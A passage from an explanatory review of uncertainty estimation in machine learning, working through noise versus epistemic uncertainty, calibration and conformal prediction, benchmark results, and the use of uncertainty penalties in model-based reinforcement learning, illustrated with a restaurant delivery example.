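Their alternative starts from the decision a prediction is used to make and the loss from getting it wrong. It defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available choice under the model's own probabilities. If the loss is squared error, the best choice is the mean and the uncertainty is the variance, while for negative log-likelihood the uncertainty is the entropy.

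The two earlier courier models put the average time for 20 kilometres at 40 and 60 minutes. The best forecast under squared error is 50 minutes, and its uncertainty is the total variance of 125. Learning which model is right would reduce that variance by 100.

Now suppose that the restaurant only has to predict whether the food will arrive within an hour, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer. The food is almost certain to arrive in time under the first model and has a one-half chance under the second. "Yes" is therefore wrong a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty is 0.25. Learning which model is right wouldn't lower this, because "yes" is the best answer or tied for best under both. The expected loss would be almost 0 if the first model is right and 0.5 if the second is, which still averages 0.25. Doubt about the courier therefore adds nothing to the uncertainty here, although it makes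 up most of the uncertainty in the earlier decision.

How much of the uncertainty is reducible also depends on which data the restaurant can collect. Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part as the expected fall in uncertainty if data were gathered without limit under a stated policy. If the two models agree up to 10 kilometres, recording ordinary orders leaves all 125, while riding 20 kilometres removes 100.

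Bickford Smith and colleagues also distinguish a model's uncertainty from its performance and from the spread of the real outputs. If the true average at 20 kilometres is 70 minutes, the forecast of 50 has an average squared error of 425. The spread of real deliveries is 25, and the model's uncertainty is still 125. Only real deliveries at that distance could reveal the error of 425, so they insist on testing a model against outside evidence before trusting it. They also criticise Kendall and Gal's claim that noise uncertainty does not rise on unfamiliar inputs, a claim the street-scene results contradict.

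In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) build on this account but keep the two familiar terms. They draw outcomes from the model and score the true distribution on them, the reverse of the usual test. The average loss splits into three parts. With the negative log-likelihood, two are the standard noise and disagreement terms, and other losses give other published measures. The third is bias, the gap between the averaged model and the truth. The model's predictions are enough to compute the first two parts but not the bias.

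### How a stiff curve turns error into noise

Bias does not simply go missing from the two-part estimate. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that a network counts it as noise. Nix and Weigend's network did this on the laser recording. At an input with plenty of data,

expected learned variance = (true mean − fitted mean)² + true noise variance.

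Suppose the restaurant now has a thousand trips at each whole kilometre from 0 to 20. Riders tire as before, which adds 0.02(x − 5)² to the average time at x kilometres, and the noise variance is 1. The restaurant fits a straight line by least squares, then fits a flexible variance to the squared errors. At 20 kilometres the line is 1.27 units too low, so the fitted variance is 2.6, which is the noise variance of 1 plus the line's squared error of 1.6. With 21,000 trips, the variance from uncertainty about the line is only about 0.0002 there.

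The restaurant would wrongly conclude that deliveries at 20 kilometres are very noisy and that there is almost nothing left to learn. It could remove the 1.6 by adding a squared term to the model, without making any more deliveries. The total of 2.6 is the correct average squared error, and a 95% interval built from it covers about 97% of deliveries at that distance. Within the range of the data, then, the only mistake is counting the 1.6 as noise. Beyond that range, at 30 kilometres, the line is 7.3 units too low, and there are no recorded errors to widen the interval.

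A neural network is flexible enough to fit the curve, but training usually limits that flexibility. Stopping early or penalising large weights makes a network less sensitive to random variation in its data, but also less able to fit the curve. Jiménez and colleagues point out that this reduces the disagreement between networks while increasing their shared error. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty therefore falls even though part of the true epistemic uncertainty has grown.

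The test curve oscillates about seven times between 0 and 0.4, where there is very little noise, and then becomes smooth and noisy. An ensemble of ten mean-variance networks failed to fit the oscillations. It estimated high noise and low epistemic uncertainty there, the reverse of the truth. With 100 training points, the average epistemic variance was 0.007 (a standard deviation of about 0.08), while the average bias was 0.147. With 500 points, the variance fell to 0.004 (a standard deviation of about 0.06), and the bias was still 0.100.

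They also object that an ensemble's disagreement leaves out how the predictions would change with a different data set, because all its members train on the same one. To measure this variation together with the effect of random starts, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 data sets from the same curve and trained ten networks on each. With 100 points, the variance across all 200 networks averaged 0.041, about six times the ensemble's 0.007.

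The missing variation between data sets probably doesn't explain that whole gap. In the same experiment, random starts accounted for more of the variance than data sets did at almost every input, so an ensemble that captured the full effect of random starts should have given more than half of the total variance. The ensemble also trained for half as many passes through the data as the 200 networks, which may have contributed to the gap.

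A test on New York taxi journeys fits their account better. They divided 1.2 million journeys into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each. The variance of the predictions averaged 0.0129, and random starts accounted for 0.0096 of that. An ensemble trained on 1% of the journeys gave a variance of 0.0083, close to the contribution of random starts alone.

Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. That advice suits ensembles and dropout in their tests, but not every method, because an epistemic estimate can also be much too large. On the synthetic curve with 100 points, a Laplace approximation gave an average epistemic variance of 4.2, about a hundred times the variance across the 200 networks and far more than the bias could account for.

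### One bit that more data cannot remove

In the best-known definition, from Kendall and Gal, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that enough data can remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition conflicts with the standard way of measuring epistemic uncertainty. The proof needs only two inputs, X = 0 and X = 1, and one hidden bit.

In the restaurant example, X = 0 is the near bank of a river and X = 1 is the far bank. Every order so far came from the near bank, where each order is independently equally likely to arrive warm or cold. The hidden bit is whether the bridge is open to bicycles. Far-bank orders all arrive warm if it is open and cold if it is closed. Open and closed are equally likely beforehand, and the restaurant has no other information about the bridge.

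The first far-bank order therefore has a 50% chance of arriving cold, an uncertainty of one bit (log 2, or 0.69 in the units used above). Anyone who knew whether the bridge was open could predict the outcome perfectly, so none of this uncertainty is noise. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is the information that the state of the bridge would give about the outcome, which here is the whole bit. Near-bank deliveries are coin tosses whether the bridge is open or closed, so even a million of them give no information about the bridge. The uncertainty stays at exactly one bit until the first far-bank delivery, which removes it.

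If "epistemic" means removable by more training data, a division into noise and epistemic uncertainty has no place for this part of the uncertainty, which is neither. Young proposes three parts: noise, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove. Uncertainty about the courier's slope is of the second kind, because data from more short trips would remove it, and uncertainty about a change in riders' behaviour that begins at 12 kilometres is of the third.

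Young anticipates the obvious defence that "removable" always meant removable by some data, wherever they come from. Young replies that this concedes the point, because whether uncertainty is removable then depends on which data one may collect. Other descriptions already allow for this. *JUCAL* defines epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of the true distribution of outputs, which fits the far-bank bit, and says separately that it should shrink with more data. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, explains that risk analysts speak of reducing epistemic uncertainty mainly by collecting different types of data. Young accepts that the general idea is not new and claims the proof as the contribution.

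The stronger part of Young's reply is about practice. Some systems collect more samples from the usual source for the inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty, and researchers often validate an estimate of this uncertainty by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows. Both practices make sense only for uncertainty that more of the same data removes. More of the usual data can even increase measured epistemic uncertainty. In one of Young's examples, two hypotheses give the same predictions inside the training range but different ones outside it. As the training set grew from 2 points to 32, the uncertainty about an input outside the range that came from not knowing which hypothesis was right rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145, because the extra points made the hypotheses' predictions easier to tell apart.

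The contradiction is exact only if the usual data never come from the far bank. Young also works out the case where a few do and the bridge predicts the outcome only 90% of the time. The epistemic part then starts at 0.368. If one order in 10,000 comes from the far bank, the bounds imply that at least a quarter of the epistemic part remains after 7,800 orders and at most 0.018 after 100,000. Ten deliveries made only to the far bank would reduce it to 0.006 or less. With any overlap, the usual definition is eventually correct, but this can take more data than anyone could realistically collect.

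### Disagreement that reflects how the networks trained

Young also proves two results about ensembles. In the first, the members' disagreement vanishes while the epistemic uncertainty remains. It concerns networks that learn from many tasks drawn from the same distribution, such as a forecaster trained on records from thousands of cities, half of them with open bridges. Predicting 50% for every first far-bank order gives the lowest average loss. The theorem assumes that the networks can represent this prediction, that no other prediction does as well, and that training reaches it from any random start. All the members then predict 50%, so their disagreement is zero.

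To check this, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the version in which the bridge predicts the outcome 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 throughout training, but the ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

These trained ensembles are not overconfident, because a 50% forecast is the best possible across the cities and would pass any calibration check there. But they wrongly attribute all the uncertainty to noise, which matters to someone deciding whether to send a rider across the bridge.

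The second result shows how disagreement can depend on the scale of the random starting weights. Suppose a model predicts time as one weight times distance plus another times the number of hills, and every recorded trip was flat. The gradient for the hill weight is always zero, so this weight keeps its random starting value. For a trip with three hills, the members' predictions then have a standard deviation of 0.3 if the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 3 if the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, although neither figure is based on any data about hills.

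Young proves this for linear models with more weights than examples, trained on noiseless outputs by gradient descent until they fit the data exactly. The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct variance, where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and τ is the standard deviation of the true weights under the prior. In a test with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members, the measured variance differed from this formula by a median of 1.9%, and it matched the correct variance only when α equaled τ.

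Ordinary deep ensembles meet neither set of assumptions because they usually train on one data set, stop before full convergence and are not linear. Young places them somewhere between the two cases. In the second result, the factor (α/τ)² is the same at every input, so the ensemble can get the size of the variance wrong but still ranks inputs exactly as the correct variance would. Something similar may explain why disagreement among ten networks separated solid from liquid boron nitride almost perfectly, even though the resulting intervals for the solid needed recalibration.

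### The same error under different labels

These disputes do not change the basic failure of a noise-only estimate. When riders tire, the straight line's average squared error at 20 kilometres is 21.6, of which 18.5 comes from the line's wrong form. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether such error is noise or epistemic uncertainty. Some researchers define noise as whatever error the best model of the chosen type would still make with unlimited data, which includes error from the wrong form. Others count this error as epistemic because one can choose a better type of model.

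| Definition of noise | Noise | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What remains if the true relation is known | 1 | 20.6 | 21.6 |
| What remains with the best straight line | 19.5 | 2.1 | 21.6 |

The variance that the restaurant estimates from its eleven trips averages 1.04 under either definition, far below 21.6. Deliveries at 20 kilometres would reveal the shortfall whichever definition is used.

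The size of the shortfall is harder to establish in advance. Suppose the restaurant considers two relations that agree exactly up to 10 kilometres and differ by 4 units, or 20 minutes, at 20 kilometres. If it gives the second relation a probability p, its doubt about which is right adds 16p(1 − p) to the variance at 20 kilometres. That is 4 if p is 0.5, 1.4 if p is 0.1 and 0.16 if p is 0.01. Every record from a trip of up to 10 kilometres is equally probable under both relations, so these records cannot change p, however many there are. The restaurant has to set p from what it knows about riders and roads, or make a delivery at 20 kilometres. If the two averages are known and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit, one such delivery would point to the wrong relation only about 2% of the time.

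## Why ordinary tests miss the failure and which tests reveal it

The usual way to test a model's intervals is to set aside a random share of the records, train the model on the rest and count how many of the set-aside outputs fall inside their intervals. Like the training data, a random share contains few or no examples from regions where data are scarce. The restaurant's test is therefore unlikely to include any deliveries at around 20 kilometres, and the restaurant can't measure how far off its intervals are at that distance without them.

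Suppose that 1% of the test inputs lie in a sparse region where the intervals contain only 20% of the outputs, and that coverage is 95.76% for the other 99%. Overall coverage is then

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 95.76% = 95.0%,

exactly the stated level. Intervals that are slightly too wide in the dense region make up for the failure in the sparse one. If coverage in the dense region were exactly 95%, the overall figure would be 94.25%. A test set of 1,000 inputs could not reliably reveal that shortfall, because chance alone typically moves its coverage by 0.7 percentage points.

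The test set still contains evidence of the failure. About ten of the 1,000 inputs lie in the sparse region, and about eight of their outputs fall outside the intervals. If coverage there were 95%, the chance of eight or more misses in ten would be less than two in a billion. These eight misses go unnoticed because the overall figure combines them with about 42 from the dense region.

Coverage also counts a narrow miss the same as a huge one. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* therefore recommends also checking pulls, which are errors divided by the stated standard deviation. Pulls should average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors in both regions are normal, the average squared pull in this example is about 1.5 instead of 1, and the ten sparse inputs account for about 40% of the total. That average is a clear warning, but it doesn't show where the problem is, because intervals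 that are too narrow everywhere could produce the same value.

### Rescaling every interval

A common way to recalibrate is to multiply all the predicted variances by one constant, chosen to bring the average squared pull on held-out data to 1. In the example, the constant is 1.52, which makes every interval 23% wider. Coverage rises from 95.76% to 98.8% in the dense region, where it was already too high, and from 20% to 24% in the sparse one. The sparse intervals would need to be nearly eight times as wide to reach 95%, so no single constant suits both regions. A constant chosen to give the right overall coverage would leave the intervals unchanged, because overall coverage is already 95%.

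More flexible corrections have a similar limit if they use only the predicted distribution, because they must treat two inputs with the same predicted distribution alike. A noise-only estimate can easily be the same for a 4-kilometre trip and a 20-kilometre one, so no such correction can widen one interval without widening the other.

Temperature scaling, the usual way to recalibrate a classifier, divides all the class scores by one constant. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested it on ImageNet photographs in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but the scaled network was no better than an ordinary one at giving wrong answers a higher uncertainty than right ones.

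### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction in the 1990s. It guarantees a chosen coverage without assuming that the model is right or that the noise is normal. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Divide the records into a training part and a calibration part, say with 99 trips in the calibration part.
2. Fit any model to the training part.
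3. Record the size of the model's error on each calibration trip.
4. Sort the n errors and take the one at position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, for 95% coverage. With 99 trips, this is the 95th smallest. Call it q.
5. For a new order, give the interval from q below the prediction to q above it.

The guarantee requires the 99 calibration trips and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of the hundred trips is equally probable. The new trip's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error, however good or bad the model is. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out that exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution.

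The 95% is an average over new inputs, so intervals can satisfy it even with 20% coverage in a region that produces 1% of the orders. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, no method can guarantee the stated coverage at every input without assumptions about the distribution. The restaurant could calibrate long trips separately if it had enough of them. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that the guarantee fails when the permitted miss rate is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration trips. A 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 trips. With only 18, step 4 would require the 19th smallest error, which doesn't exist.

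An order from 20 kilometres breaks exchangeability, because its error is likely to be larger than those of the short trips. The interval is no wider for this order, since q is the same at every distance. If the line is fitted to eleven trips and q is calculated from many calibration trips of 0 to 10 kilometres, q is about 2.1 units. The interval then covers about 77% of deliveries at 20 kilometres if the true relation is straight, and about 11% if riders tire as before.

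The interval's width can vary between orders if step 3 divides each error by the model's predicted standard deviation and step 5 multiplies q by the predicted standard deviation for the new order. The width at 20 kilometres then depends on how the model extrapolates that standard deviation. Disagreement within an ensemble may widen the interval there, but there is no reason to expect a noise-only estimate to do so.

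### Calibrating for different inputs

If the restaurant knows how new orders will differ from old ones, it can give more weight to the calibration trips that resemble the new orders. Suppose half of the orders at a new branch are long, but only 10 of the 1,000 calibration trips were. The weight of a long or short trip is the share of trips of that kind at the new branch divided by their share in the calibration data, which gives 50 for a long trip and about 0.5 for a short one. The restaurant then chooses q so that the trips with errors up to q carry the required share of the total weight.

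The ten long trips carry half of the weight, so q depends heavily on ten errors. By a common rule of thumb, the weighted trips are only about as informative as 40 equally weighted ones. The new order also needs a weight, because its own error is unknown and could be of any size. For a long order, that weight is 50 out of a total of 1,050, or 4.8%. If this share exceeded 5%, a 95% interval would be infinitely wide.

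Reweighting works only if the calibration data overlap with all of the new inputs, because the weight for a distance with no calibration trips would require dividing by zero. It also assumes that distance and time are related in the same way at the new branch, and its guarantee again holds only on average, this time over the new branch's orders.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) takes its calibration errors from extrapolation. It fits formulas that predict a language model's loss from the amount of computing and data, then uses them to predict larger cases than those it fitted. To calibrate these predictions, it sorts the fitted cases along the quantity to be extrapolated and collects prediction errors along that axis. This method matches the intended use better than refitting the formula to resampled data and reporting the spread, which shrinks as the number of cases grows. However, calibrating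 along the axis still assumes that the next step outwards is no harder to predict than the earlier ones.

### Four methods that look alike inside the data

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* compared four methods on a curve with one input, using training data from only part of the range: a Gaussian process, an ordinary network with split conformal prediction, a Bayesian network with independent normal weights, and a repulsive ensemble, whose members train together with a penalty for being alike.

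Inside the training range, all four methods followed the curve about equally well, with intervals of similar width and coverage close to every stated level. An ordinary held-out test would have given no reason to prefer one of them. When the test also included points outside the training range, the coverage of all four clearly departed from the stated levels, and their pulls, which had been close to a standard normal distribution, became wider and distorted.

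The intervals outside the data differed because the methods extend the curve differently. One curve is not enough to establish which method is best, and according to the review, a Gaussian process with a well-chosen kernel can do better a short distance outside the data.

Ordinary scores also miss mistakes about the source of uncertainty, because they use only the final probabilities. In a second comparison, with two crescent-shaped classes, the training data omitted a square in the middle. A Bayesian network with independent weights had the same calibration error (0.032) as a slow sampling method that approaches exact Bayesian inference, and nearly the same average squared error in its probabilities (0.049 against 0.047). Yet the network with independent weights attributed uncertainty in the missing square to noise, while the sampling method clearly distinguished overlap between the classes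 from missing data.

### What detection scores leave out

The usual detection score, as in the test with Alchemy molecules, is how often a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. It depends only on the order of the uncertainties. Suppose a model gives every familiar input a standard deviation of 1 and every unfamiliar input 1.1, but its errors on the unfamiliar inputs have a standard deviation of 8. The model gets a perfect detection score, but its 95% intervals contain only 21% of the outputs for unfamiliar inputs.

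Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors also require different scores. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best possible detection score is the density of the unfamiliar inputs divided by the density of the training inputs. This is the same ratio as the weights for the restaurant's new branch, and it doesn't depend on the model's predictions or the true outputs. If delivery times followed a known straight line, a 20-kilometre order would still be unfamiliar, but the restaurant could predict its delivery time well.

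Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic uncertainty estimates identified each network's excess error over the best possible prediction, then compared this with a ranking by how well the methods detected unfamiliar images. They calculated excess error on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with labels from about fifty people per image, which provide a reference for the true class probabilities. The rank correlation was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training images and 0.04 when they were very different.

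Unstable rankings are an unlikely explanation, because the excess-error rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93. Agreement was better under two other loss functions (0.22 to 0.53) and when the task was estimating people's ages from photographs (0.64 and 0.47). Detection is therefore sometimes a fair guide to which method finds errors, but a researcher can't tell when it is without measuring the errors.

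*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* shows how much test results depend on which unfamiliar inputs are chosen. Models were trained on white wines, and their epistemic estimates were used to detect red ones. Red wines lie far from white ones in their chemical measurements, and most methods detected them easily. An ensemble gave a random red wine a higher uncertainty than a random white one 97% of the time, and a version of SNGP, the distance-aware network described earlier, did so 98% of the time. When the comparison was limited to red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, the ensemble's figure fell to 67% and SNGP's to 55%, close to chance. A classifier trained on both types could still tell these wines apart 95% of the time.

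SNGP nevertheless tracked the computed reference value for epistemic uncertainty within the white wines much better than the ensembles did, so choosing between the two by the equal-distance test alone would have been a mistake. But this comparison also used rank correlation, so it doesn't establish that either method's intervals are the right size.

### The 2024 disentanglement benchmark and what followed

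In 2024, Mucsányi and colleagues ran the first large comparison of how well methods separate noise from epistemic uncertainty. They tested nineteen methods on two collections of photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods produce a range of plausible class probabilities, from which a formula estimates noise and disagreement separately. On ImageNet, the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data, but they estimated that this accounts for 0.45 at most. They concluded that the formulas fail to separate noise from disagreement.

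Later researchers have questioned this use of correlation. On CIFAR-10H, Paplhám and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the true noise and the true excess error, so accurate estimates of the two would also be strongly correlated there. *A Ground-Truth Framework* generated synthetic outputs with known true values for thirteen real data sets. Noise and the correct epistemic variance had an average correlation of 0.42, and most methods' estimates were only slightly more correlated. Neither result directly refutes the ImageNet figure, but a high correlation alone is no longer convincing evidence of failure.

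The 2024 benchmark also showed that detection scores can be misleading. The method that best distinguished ordinary photographs from artificially corrupted ones had been prepared with corruptions of exactly that type and strength. Its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were one level stronger.

As corruptions became more severe, accuracy on ImageNet fell below 25%, but most methods still rated wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones almost as reliably as before. On CIFAR-10, this ranking got worse as accuracy fell. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the much larger variety of images in ImageNet may explain the difference. Their corrupted photographs still showed the same classes as the training images, so the ImageNet result may not extend to new kinds of input.

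The benchmark used networks trained on plentiful data. A follow-up, *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), instead changed the training data by using fewer examples or shuffling some of the labels. Such experiments are useful because the researcher knows which estimate should change. Shuffling labels, for example, adds noise, so the noise estimate should rise. It did, in nearly the same way for pictures of clothing and for CIFAR-10, and the choice of method mattered much more than the choice of data.

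### Tests that create missing data

A test for missing data can likewise remove data on purpose. The restaurant could fit its line to only the six trips of 0 to 5 kilometres and test the noise-only intervals on trips of 6 to 10 kilometres. If the true relation is straight, coverage averages 75%, compared with 93% when the line is fitted to all eleven trips and tested on new trips of the same distances.

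Region-based tests can also reveal a wrong functional form. Suppose the restaurant has a hundred trips at each distance and riders tire as before. A line fitted to the trips of up to 5 kilometres misses the average time at 10 kilometres by about 1.1 units, and the noise-only interval covers 81% of deliveries there. Including the 10-kilometre trips in the training data raises that coverage to 94%. Holding them out therefore reveals that the relationship is curved, but it understates the failure at longer distances. At 20 kilometres, the interval from a line fitted to all the trips covers only about 1% of deliveries.

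With many inputs, a complete test could have four parts:

1. **Hold out regions.** Divide the inputs into clusters and leave out one whole cluster at a time. Where there are natural groups, such as molecules with the same skeleton or patients from one hospital, use those instead. Refit the model and repeat any recalibration without the held-out cluster, since its examples would otherwise reveal the answer.
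2. **Measure coverage and likelihood by distance.** Sort the test inputs by how far they are from the nearest training example, or by the density of the training data around them, and report each band separately. Distance from the centre of the data would miss a gap in the middle. With 100 examples in a band, a true coverage of 95% has a sampling error of 2.2 percentage points, and with 20 examples it has one of 4.9. Likelihood adds the size of the misses, since coverage is zero whether the outputs lie three standard deviations away or sixty.
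3. **Thin out one region.** Remove most of its training examples, retrain several times and check that uncertainty rises there. If the model fits each distance freely and the restaurant cuts the trips at one distance from 20 to 2, the variance of the prediction error should rise from 1.05 to 1.50 times the noise variance. A fitted noise variance instead falls on average, from 0.95 to 0.50. The removed trips can then serve as test data, to check whether the uncertainty rose by enough.
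4. **Report the width of the intervals beside their coverage.** An infinitely wide interval always contains the output. A useful comparison is the interval that contains the middle 95% of all training outputs, which ignores the input altogether.

*Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data* (Chen and Ferson, 2026) uses several of these ideas to test a new method. Chen and Ferson trained on inputs near the centre of each data set and held out those beyond a distance threshold. Their method measures the discrepancy between predictions and outputs on calibration examples, then fits upper and lower limits to how that discrepancy changes with distance. Beyond the edge of the training data, it widens each prediction by the upper limit to produce a probability box, a pair of curves meant to enclose the true cumulative distribution of the output.

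The table compares coverage for a mean-variance network, which estimates only noise, with the breadth of the new method's boxes. A breadth of 1 equals the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all outputs in the data set. Both models used half of the available training data.

| Data set | Noise-only coverage, near | Noise-only coverage, far | New method's breadth, near | New method's breadth, far |
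|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 26% | 15% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Concrete strength | 70% | 62% | 2.5 | 13.0 |
| Building energy | 77% | 62% | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 97% | 86% | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Naval propulsion | 100% | 50% | 234.6 | 241.6 |
| Power plant | 100% | 73% | 65.4 | 75.0 |
| Wine quality | 54% | 45% | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Yacht resistance | 69% | 46% | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The noise-only network's coverage was lower on inputs far from the training data in all eight data sets. On the naval data, it fell from 100% to 50%. A random held-out set would probably have missed this failure. On several other data sets, coverage was already poor near the training data, so epistemic uncertainty was missing there too.

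The new method's boxes contained 100% of the outputs, to the nearest percentage point, both near the training data and far from it. But a box spanning the 5th to 95th percentiles of the outputs would have a width of 1 and contain 90% of the whole data set. The new method's boxes were wider than that everywhere except near the yacht training data. On the naval data, they were more than 200 times as wide, and hardly wider far from the training data than near it. A Bayesian network in the same tests covered between 89% and 100% of the distant outputs, so much of the extra width may have been unnecessary.

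## What happens when decisions rest on the estimate

Suppose the restaurant is choosing a site for a second branch from a hundred candidates, and a model predicts how much extra profit each would bring. In fact, none would bring any. Ninety of the sites are in districts like those in the restaurant's records, where the model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten are in unfamiliar districts, where the standard deviation is 2. The errors average zero in both groups.

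The restaurant picks the site with the highest prediction. The largest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, and the largest of ninety averages 2.47. The highest prediction therefore averages about 3.1 among the distant sites and about 0.25 among the near ones. The restaurant picks a distant site more than 99% of the time and then earns about 3.1 less than it expected. Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimizer's curse. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, an online survey, lists correcting for it as one use of uncertainty estimates.

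If profits fluctuate equally at every site, a penalty based on a noise-only estimate lowers all hundred scores by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Subtracting two standard deviations of the prediction error instead takes 0.2 from the near sites and 4 from the distant ones. The best near site then scores 0.05 on average and the best distant one −0.9, so a near site usually comes first. A distant site still comes first about one time in five, when one of the ten has an unusually large error.

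The penalty can also rule out a distant site that really is better. A distant site worth 2 would beat the best near site only about 15% of the time. A fixed penalty can also be too small when the search is wider. With a thousand distant sites instead of ten, the highest estimate among them would be 6.5 on average, and still 2.5 after the penalty.

### Planning with a learned model

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most reward. Model-based methods learn to predict the result of each action, then use these predictions to compare plans. They can search very many plans, so they easily find ones that look good only because the predictions are wrong.

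Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced an algorithm called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). It uses five mean-variance networks, each trained on a different random resample of the recorded data. To choose an action, PETS follows these steps:

1. Propose many sequences of actions.
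2. For each sequence, start 20 simulated copies of the current state, called particles, and assign each one to a network.
3. At every step, draw each particle's next state from the distribution its network predicts.
4. Average the reward over the particles, then propose new sequences similar to the best ones and repeat.
5. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, then plan again from the new state.

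After each trial, PETS adds the new records to its data and retrains the networks. In one version, each particle keeps the same network for the whole plan. The spread among particles that share a network then measures noise, and the spread among the networks' averages measures epistemic uncertainty.

On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed 1/8 as much data as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization, two methods that learn without a predictive model. PETS scores each plan by its average reward across the particles, without subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. Because the particles drift apart over time, uncertain predictions about the distant future matter less to the choice of action.

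Chua and colleagues also warned that a mean-variance network's predicted variance is arbitrary at unfamiliar states, because the training loss doesn't constrain it there. They saw it occasionally collapse to zero or explode towards infinity, which can disrupt planning. They therefore keep the variance between the lowest and highest values found on the training data. This prevents extreme values but doesn't account for errors in the predicted mean, and neither does the preset level in Segonne and colleagues' method.

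Chua and colleagues compared four kinds of model on four tasks. The ensemble of mean-variance networks ranked first, followed by a single mean-variance network, an ensemble of deterministic networks (which predict only one outcome) and a single deterministic network. The model with only a noise estimate thus ranked above the one that measured only disagreement between networks, which is not what we would expect if missing data were a planner's main problem. The difference may be small, since they call both models "close seconds".

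Two explanations are plausible, although Chua and colleagues tested neither. First, the simulator adds no randomness, so the learned variance probably reflected places where the network fitted its data badly, which a planner should take into account. Second, PETS keeps collecting data, so if an overly optimistic prediction leads the robot into an unfamiliar state, the next model learns from what happened there.

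Moberg and colleagues later ran PETS with one mean-variance network and with an ensemble of five. The single network did poorly on a task with a pole on a moving cart, but did about as well as the ensemble on a seven-jointed robot arm. In Chua and colleagues' comparison, the ensemble of mean-variance networks had come first on every task except the cart task. But Chua and colleagues compared final performance, while Moberg and colleagues tracked reward throughout training, so a single network may simply have learned more slowly.

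### When the model is too small

The learned variance can be more useful than disagreement when a network is too small to represent the true relation. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, using the curve x + sin(4x) + sin(13x) and 5,000 noise-free training points. A large network fitted the curve, and disagreement within an ensemble of such networks was high outside the training range, as it should be. Smaller networks missed many bends. Their learned variances were high at those bends, but the ensembles' disagreement and dropout's spread did not reliably reflect the errors.

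The next experiment used Acrobot, a simulated gymnast swinging on a bar. The program learned partly from real experience and partly from short sequences simulated by a learned model, an approach known as Dyna. Models with only 4 or 16 hidden units were so inaccurate that using them severely damaged learning.

The selective version gives less weight to simulated sequences with high total predicted variance. The weight of a sequence is proportional to exp(−variance/0.1). If the total variances after one, two and three steps are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, the weights are 81%, 18% and 1%, so learning relies mostly on the one-step prediction. With this change, even the model with 4 hidden units let the program learn faster than it did without a model, and the final performance was just as good.

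When Abbas and colleagues replaced the learned variance with an ensemble's disagreement, performance was similar at first but collapsed later in training, presumably because the networks had converged on the same wrong predictions. In another test, with 20 small networks, the sum of learned variance and disagreement tracked the true error better than either alone throughout training.

Abbas and colleagues measured the correlations on states the program had already visited, so these results are consistent with noise estimates failing away from the training data.

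### A penalty when no new data can arrive

In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed set of records, so it can't test whether a plan that looks good would fail. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) therefore subtracts λu from the predicted reward at each step, where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Their theory shows why this could work. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let J(π) be the true total reward of policy π, M(π) the total reward the model predicts and e(π) the total penalty. If u is never smaller than the model's error and λ is large enough, J(π) and M(π) differ by at most e(π). MOPO chooses the policy π* with the largest M − e. For any other policy π,

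J(π*) ≥ M(π*) − e(π*) ≥ M(π) − e(π) ≥ J(π) − 2e(π).

The first and last steps follow from the bound on the model's error, and the middle step holds because π* has the highest penalised reward. The policy that produced the training data should have a small penalty, because the model was trained on the states that policy visits. So π*, the policy MOPO selects, should do nearly as well as that policy, or better.

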